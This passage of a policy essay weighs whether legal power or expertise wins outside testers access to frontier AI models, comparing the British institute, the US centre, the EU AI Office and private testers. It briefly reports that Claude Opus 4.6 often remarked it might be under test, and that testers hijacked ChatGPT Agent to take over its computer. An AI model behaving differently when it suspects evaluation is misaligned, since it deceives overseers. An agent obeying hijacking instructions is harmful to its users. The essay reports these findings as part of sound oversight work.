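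The two organisations are good evidence that expertise can win access without a state's authority. Neither could offer a lab favourable laws, government contracts or a public appearance with a prime minister. Access is also less likely to require a budget of £66 million, since Apollo worked with the same companies on far less. A lab may be more interested in a small group that is among the best in the world at one difficult problem than in a larger organisation that does many things competently.

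But these groups mostly study whether models can work alone, deceive people or speed up AI research, and this research requires little classified information. They would have less to tell a lab about biological weapons or the methods of foreign hackers.

Their success also does not show that a British government body could have kept its access in September 2026 by testing better. METR is American and is not backed by a foreign intelligence agency. None of the reports of the White House's request said whether it also covered private testers abroad. If Apollo's London staff kept their access that month, Washington was worried about a foreign government having access, and if they lost it, about any foreign access.

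### What labs let private testers publish

A private tester depends on the lab for access to future models, and has no minister to intervene if the lab refuses. The lab can therefore ask for a say in what the tester publishes. METR wrote in its GPT-5 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. METR added that the other reports on its website had not required this approval.

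A right of approval is a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it also lets a company soften or block an embarrassing conclusion. Readers cannot tell how OpenAI used this right, since they see only the approved version. METR at least disclosed the condition, so readers can take it into account. Deeper access may make the problem worse, because a lab has more grounds to check what testers write when they know more of its secrets.

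Labs can also choose how to present a tester's work in their own documents. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's advice against releasing the early version of Claude Opus 4, but it did so at launch, when it could report the problem and the fix together. Apollo had not repeated its tests on the final model, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's word that the fix had worked.

Short access can limit what a tester reports as much as a contract does. In January 2026 Apollo had brief access to early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's outputs often mentioned that it might be in a test. Because of this, Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's real behaviour without a lot more work, and it gave no formal assessment.

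Private testers regain some freedom once a model is on sale. They can buy access like any other customer, repeat their tests and publish the results without asking the lab. But if a tester publishes a harsh report, the lab may choose someone else next time. The British institute runs that risk too, but it can still pay its staff without the lab's help, and it can report findings to ministers that it cannot publish.

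## Does legal or political power get a tester more than expertise does?

Testers can win deep access without a government behind them, as METR has. But two public bodies have advantages that METR and the British institute lack. The US centre belongs to a government that can cut American labs off from their foreign customers, and the European AI Office can fine a lab that refuses to let it test a model. US government backing has put American testers ahead of British ones, but the European office does not yet seem to have used its legal powers on any lab.

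### A small American tester

The US centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Department of Commerce. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

Congress provided the centre with up to $10 million (£7.5 million) in the 2024 financial year, about a ninth of the British institute's current annual budget. The centre does not seem to publish its staff numbers. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre's budget may have grown since then, and its parent agency can lend it people and equipment. But Miles Brundage's comparison of the two bodies suggests the centre is still the smaller tester.

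OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the centre access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. The centre said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One model can need several evaluations, so this total is not directly comparable with the British institute's count of models.

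The centre's good access to labs doesn't prove that political backing can replace expertise, because the centre has political backing and its testers also have useful skills. In its 2025 account of working with the two governments, OpenAI credited the centre's testers with finding two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and in about half of their attempts they could take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI repaired the flaws within one business day.

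That backing can make its results less persuasive abroad. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on American models. The US commerce secretary presented the findings as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Even if the tests were sound, readers in other countries have some reason to wonder whether the centre would have publicised the opposite result as widely.

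### What Washington's support adds

The centre has no known legal power to demand a model, but other parts of its government have considerable power over the labs. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. There is no evidence that the centre has ever used export rules as a threat. It may not need to, since a company whose foreign sales depend on a department has an obvious reason to help that department's testers.

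The administration then became involved in choosing the labs' customers. Anthropic had chosen which organisations could use its Mythos models through a programme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July that both lists of partners now required government approval, under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House described participation as voluntary, but two people familiar with the matter told the broadcaster CNBC that the administration was dictating who got access. Both accounts could be true, because a company can be legally free to refuse a request and still not dare to.

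Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, told ministers on 8 July that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models. According to the committee's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Kanishka Narayan replied that Britain should build "leverage" by securing enough of the foreign technology it needs, buying from several suppliers, and developing British strengths in a few areas, including trust and safety. Byrne summed up this last aim as becoming indispensable.

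On that view, the institute's expertise helps in dealing with Washington as well as with labs, because Americans would lose something by shutting it out. The cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, however, concluded that the American restrictions showed that even allies could cut Britain off from critical technologies, MLex reported. It also concluded that the government had no framework for its technology partnerships.

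The White House's request in the autumn made explicit that American testers had priority, but nothing in Anthropic's 2025 account of its work with both governments suggests that it showed them more than it showed the British. Classified work might be different. On the public evidence, American power has affected when British testers see a model and whether they see it at all, but has had little effect on what a lab shows them once they have access.

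### The White House accord on outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, five days after news of the White House's request broke, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

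The accord is an example of how quickly political power can work. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have no known safety agreement with the British institute after its three years of work, but they accepted outside auditors within at most about ten weeks of the signing. An audit can also cover more than a model test. An auditor might examine who inside a company can use an unreleased model, or whether staff followed the company's own safety plan.

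However, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. So the first auditors may have to agree with each company on what to check.

The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, which is a more lasting problem. An auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract is in much the same position as a private tester who depends on a lab for access to its next model. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) criticises the current reliance on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. It proposes a new body to accredit and fund assessors and protect their independence.

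Two weeks before the accord was signed, a coalition of American groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. The coalition wanted compulsory independent audits and safety standards written by the government. The accord provided for outside auditors but did not make audits compulsory.

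The accord creates competition for the British institute. An American lab that has already paid for an audit has less need of a second opinion from abroad and is unlikely to hire a foreign government body as its auditor. The auditors may still use British methods, because Inspect is free and, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, independent evaluators and other national institutes already use it, including in the United States.

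### A European regulator with strong powers

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under the Act, the Commission can do the following through the office:

- demand documents and information from a model's maker;
- evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do it, if the documents are not enough or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU;
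- require access to the model through its interface or by other technical means, including source code;
- order the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's latest rate of revenue, about $68 billion a year, the largest possible fine would be about $2 billion, or 23 times the British institute's annual budget.

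Makers of new models have had to follow the rules since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its November 2025 proposal to postpone other parts of the Act did not change this date. Makers of models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU AI Office has enough powers but too few testers. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and there seems to be no official count of the technical staff. The Commission also invited bids that year for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A regulator can hire contractors to run tests, but it still needs its own staff to choose the right tests and recognise a poor one.

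There seems to be no public case of the office ordering an evaluation or fining a lab in the first four months. That is too soon to call the powers useless, and regulators often get what they want by asking, without having to use their powers. Most of the leading labs had already signed the Commission's code of practice, which explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

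The Act also leaves a gap where the British institute does its most useful work, because it does not require a lab to wait for approval before a launch and mainly concerns models that companies offer in the EU. If a lab offers a model only to selected American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, the office has little to enforce. ENISA's long wait for Anthropic's models does not show what would happen if the office made a formal demand, because ENISA lacks the office's powers.

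| | British institute | US centre | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal right to test a model | None | None known | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Its government's hold over American labs | Possible future laws, public contracts | Export controls, influence over who receives new models | Fines, removal from the EU market |
| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Unpublished | Over 125 of all kinds in 2025 |
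| Testing before release | Regular, with an interruption in autumn 2026 | Regular | None known |

The European office has legal powers but does not appear to be testing models early. This is only weak evidence that a legal right is not enough, because the office got its powers recently. The American case is stronger evidence, and it suggests that political influence matters more than law, because the American centre gets its models through voluntary agreements.

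### Britain's long argument about a legal right to test

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", but did not say that the institute would enforce the rules or gain a right to test. When asked in March 2025 about giving the institute regulatory powers, the minister Feryal Clark still spoke of the government's ambition to legislate on the most powerful systems. By July, Clark was instead defending regulation at the "point of use".

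Regulating AI at the point of use means controlling what people do with a model. The financial regulator would oversee a bank's lending software, for instance, and the medicines regulator a diagnostic tool. Ministers argue that AI is too general for one set of rules, and that these regulators understand their own industries. In April 2026 Narayan gave much the same answer when asked about compulsory independent assessments of AI with dangerous offensive abilities. He added that the institute's role was to gather evidence and inform the government's decisions.

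This works well for a bank or a hospital, which has a regulator and a reputation to lose, but badly for a criminal who uses a model to break into a company's network. The criminal has no regulator, so the best chance to prevent the harm comes earlier, when the lab builds the model and its safeguards. Ministers' better argument for voluntary testing was that the labs were cooperating, the institute was finding faults, and a law might have spoiled a relationship that other countries envied.

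Some parliamentarians wanted legislation on AI but differed on how strong it should be. In January 2026 a member of the Lords praised the institute but complained that the government had "stalled" on its promise of binding rules, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces parliamentary records. In June another peer asked for the institute to have a statutory power to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, Westminster Brief reported. In a Lords debate on 4 June, one speaker supported a milder option, a short law that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt common principles, and warned against repeating the slow progress of the Online Safety Act, according to Parallel Parliament.

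The autumn interruption in access weakened the practical case for relying on goodwill. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised Anthropic's decision with Burnham in the Commons. After an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, the science committee had already asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, in a letter of 4 September on the UK Parliament website. Ministers' language then changed. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in October he called frontier AI a question of both national security and "democratic power".

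On 13 October Byrne's committee questioned former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind and asked how they worked with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Officials from the institute appeared last.

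The committee's November report listed the missing right of access as one of ten gaps, but several of the others matter as much to a tester. Britain also has no power to halt a model's release, no independent check on companies' safety claims, and no rule requiring companies to produce evidence of safety before a launch. If the institute had only a right to test, it could discover a danger, but the lab could read the findings and launch the model anyway.

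The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that voluntary cooperation and access to talent had made the institute's work possible, and that the government should protect and strengthen both. It also proposed a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. This duty would give labs a new reason to invite testers in, since a company accused of negligence would want to show that outsiders had examined its model.

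ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a statutory regulator that licenses frontier developers and bans certain abilities, such as a model copying itself without permission. It says the government has already promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) focuses more on discrimination, privacy and people's chances of redress. The committee found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain, and that developers can too easily pass legal responsibility to the organisations that use their products. A law that addressed these concerns could leave the institute's access unchanged.

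### The institute's letter and the Prime Minister's four principles

On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors sent Burnham a four-page letter about the growing risks from advanced AI. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months" because companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models. The Straits Times also quoted them as saying that present safety techniques have "significant limitations". The directors saw no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

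Burnham quoted the letter to the Commons Liaison Committee the next day and had it published that afternoon. He called for an international agreement, which he named the Manchester Compact, based on four principles. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are, in summary:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
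- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The first principle follows closely from the directors' warning that safety techniques may not keep up. So does the third, because a company's own assurance is worth less if no one can yet prove that a method works. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date, and his office said he had been talking to the institute over the preceding days, so the letter probably put in writing advice he had already heard. A cyberattack on the work and pensions department that November had also made the subject urgent, and the business committee had asked on 18 November for evidence on a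 global convention on AI safety. The institute's experts gave Burnham the main argument for acting, and these events help to explain why he acted that week.

The third principle matters most for testers, but its published wording does not specify whether the experts would work inside the labs, visit them or test models from outside. It also does not specify who would choose the experts or what would happen if a lab refused them.

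An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for independent examiners to be based permanently inside the labs, an arrangement modelled on federal oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants. The Pentagon similarly keeps staff in its suppliers' factories to watch how they make weapons, so that it can catch problems before a finished weapon fails.

Examiners inside a lab could see what remote testers cannot, such as how the company trains a model and how its staff use it before release. But they might lose some independence after working beside the same engineers for years. The US government objected to British testers having remote access to new models, and would probably object more to British officials working inside labs in San Francisco.

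For now, Burnham is relying on persuasion. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also offered its expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. This gives the institute more influence over what counts as good testing, but no new right to test anything.

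### The case for a legal right and the case against it

A legal right of access would make the institute less dependent on labs' goodwill. A lab could not withhold its next model to punish the institute for a harsh report, and a new chief executive could not drop a predecessor's promise of access. The right would also cover companies that have never signed an agreement. It would help cooperative labs too, because they now give up engineers' time before a launch while less careful rivals do not.

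The main objection is that labs might share only what the law requires. Much of what made the institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic productive in 2025 would be very hard to write into a statute, as some examples of grudging compliance show:

| What a law could require | What a reluctant lab could offer | What the testers would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | The ordinary interface, three days before launch | Time to find faults and check repairs |
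| A version without safeguards | An early version, weaker than the final model | A reliable measure of the danger |
| Information about the safeguards | Long documents checked by lawyers | Frank answers from the engineers who built them |
| Repair of serious faults | A patch for the one attack in the report | A redesign that also stops similar attacks |

Better drafting could prevent some of this. For example, a law could require four weeks' access to a version at least as capable as the one on sale. But labs change their models and launch dates constantly, and a rule that suited the models of 2026 might not suit those of 2028.

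The objection assumes that a company under a legal duty will do nothing beyond it. But banks, which must by law answer their supervisors' questions, often volunteer information too, because a supervisor who feels misled can cause them much more trouble. A lab might reason the same way. It would also still have its present reason to cooperate, since the institute would continue to find faults the lab wants to fix.

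A second objection is that skilled staff may not want to be inspectors. The institute pays a fraction of what labs offer and attracts people partly through interesting research. An inspector has to follow procedures, keep records that a court would accept and check companies that pose little risk. No direct evidence shows how many researchers would leave, and some might prefer a job in which labs could not ignore their findings.

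Parliament could avoid much of this problem by separating testing from enforcement. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch has a legal right to evidence, but it investigates to prevent future accidents, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses airlines. The institute could likewise have a right to test models while a regulator dealt with companies that broke the rules. Labs would still know the testers' findings could reach the regulator, so they might be more guarded than they are now.

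The most serious weakness of a British law is its limited reach. Most of the leading labs are American, and Britain could enforce a judgment only against their British offices and sales. A company could respond by launching later in Britain, which would hurt British businesses more than the company. If the White House ordered a lab to withhold a model that British law required it to share, the lab would probably obey the US government, which controls its exports. A law covering only models sold in Britain would not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic was not selling that model there.

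A legal right to access would still give British ministers something to bargain with in such a dispute, though it would not guarantee access. In September 2026 a lab could do as Washington asked without breaking any British rule. With a law in place, the American government would have to negotiate an exemption or ask an ally's companies and courts to overlook an offence.

The British government also has some power as a customer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could help to set requirements for the British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure, with the national accreditation service certifying the firms that meet them. Ministers could also refuse to buy any model that the institute had not examined, and no lab could say that this exceeded British jurisdiction. But public contracts are a small part of a large lab's income, and a purchasing rule would not cover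 a model that a lab did not want to sell to the government.

### Does a tester need both?

A popular compromise is that power and expertise work only together, since a regulator needs experts to use its powers and a lab can refuse experts who have no power. The claim about regulators is easier to defend. Suppose the European AI Office asks a lab whether its new model can carry out long cyberattacks, and the lab sends a thorough report with a low score. An official who did not know how much a small token budget can lower the score might accept it as proof of safety. An experienced tester would ask about the budget first, then use the office's legal power to demand a better test.

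Contractors can fill some of that gap, so a regulator needs expertise but not necessarily its own expert staff. The office's €9 million tender will be a good test of this. If outside specialists can tell the office what to demand and how to judge the answers, a government could build a capable regulator without first building something like the British institute.

A lab can refuse an expert tester that lacks power, as Anthropic refused the institute. But METR has less power than the institute and had better access that September. An expert without power may do well as long as the lab wants the findings and no government objects. The risk of refusal is greatest when a test would embarrass the company or delay a profitable launch, which is also when the public most needs the test.

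The US centre has fewer resources than the British institute and no known legal right to a model, but its government can get it access before other testers. A much less capable American tester might get the same early access, but it would find fewer faults, and labs would have little reason to meet it every week or redesign a safeguard on its advice.

Power therefore seems to help a tester more than expertise does in getting access when a lab or a foreign government would rather refuse it, while expertise does more to make that access useful. An organisation that has only one of the two can rely on another organisation for the other. The institute's directors had no authority over any lab in November, but they persuaded a prime minister to put independent checks on the G20's agenda. The amendment that the government tabled in October would give ministers powers to inspect AI companies, but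 they would need someone who knew how to test a model.
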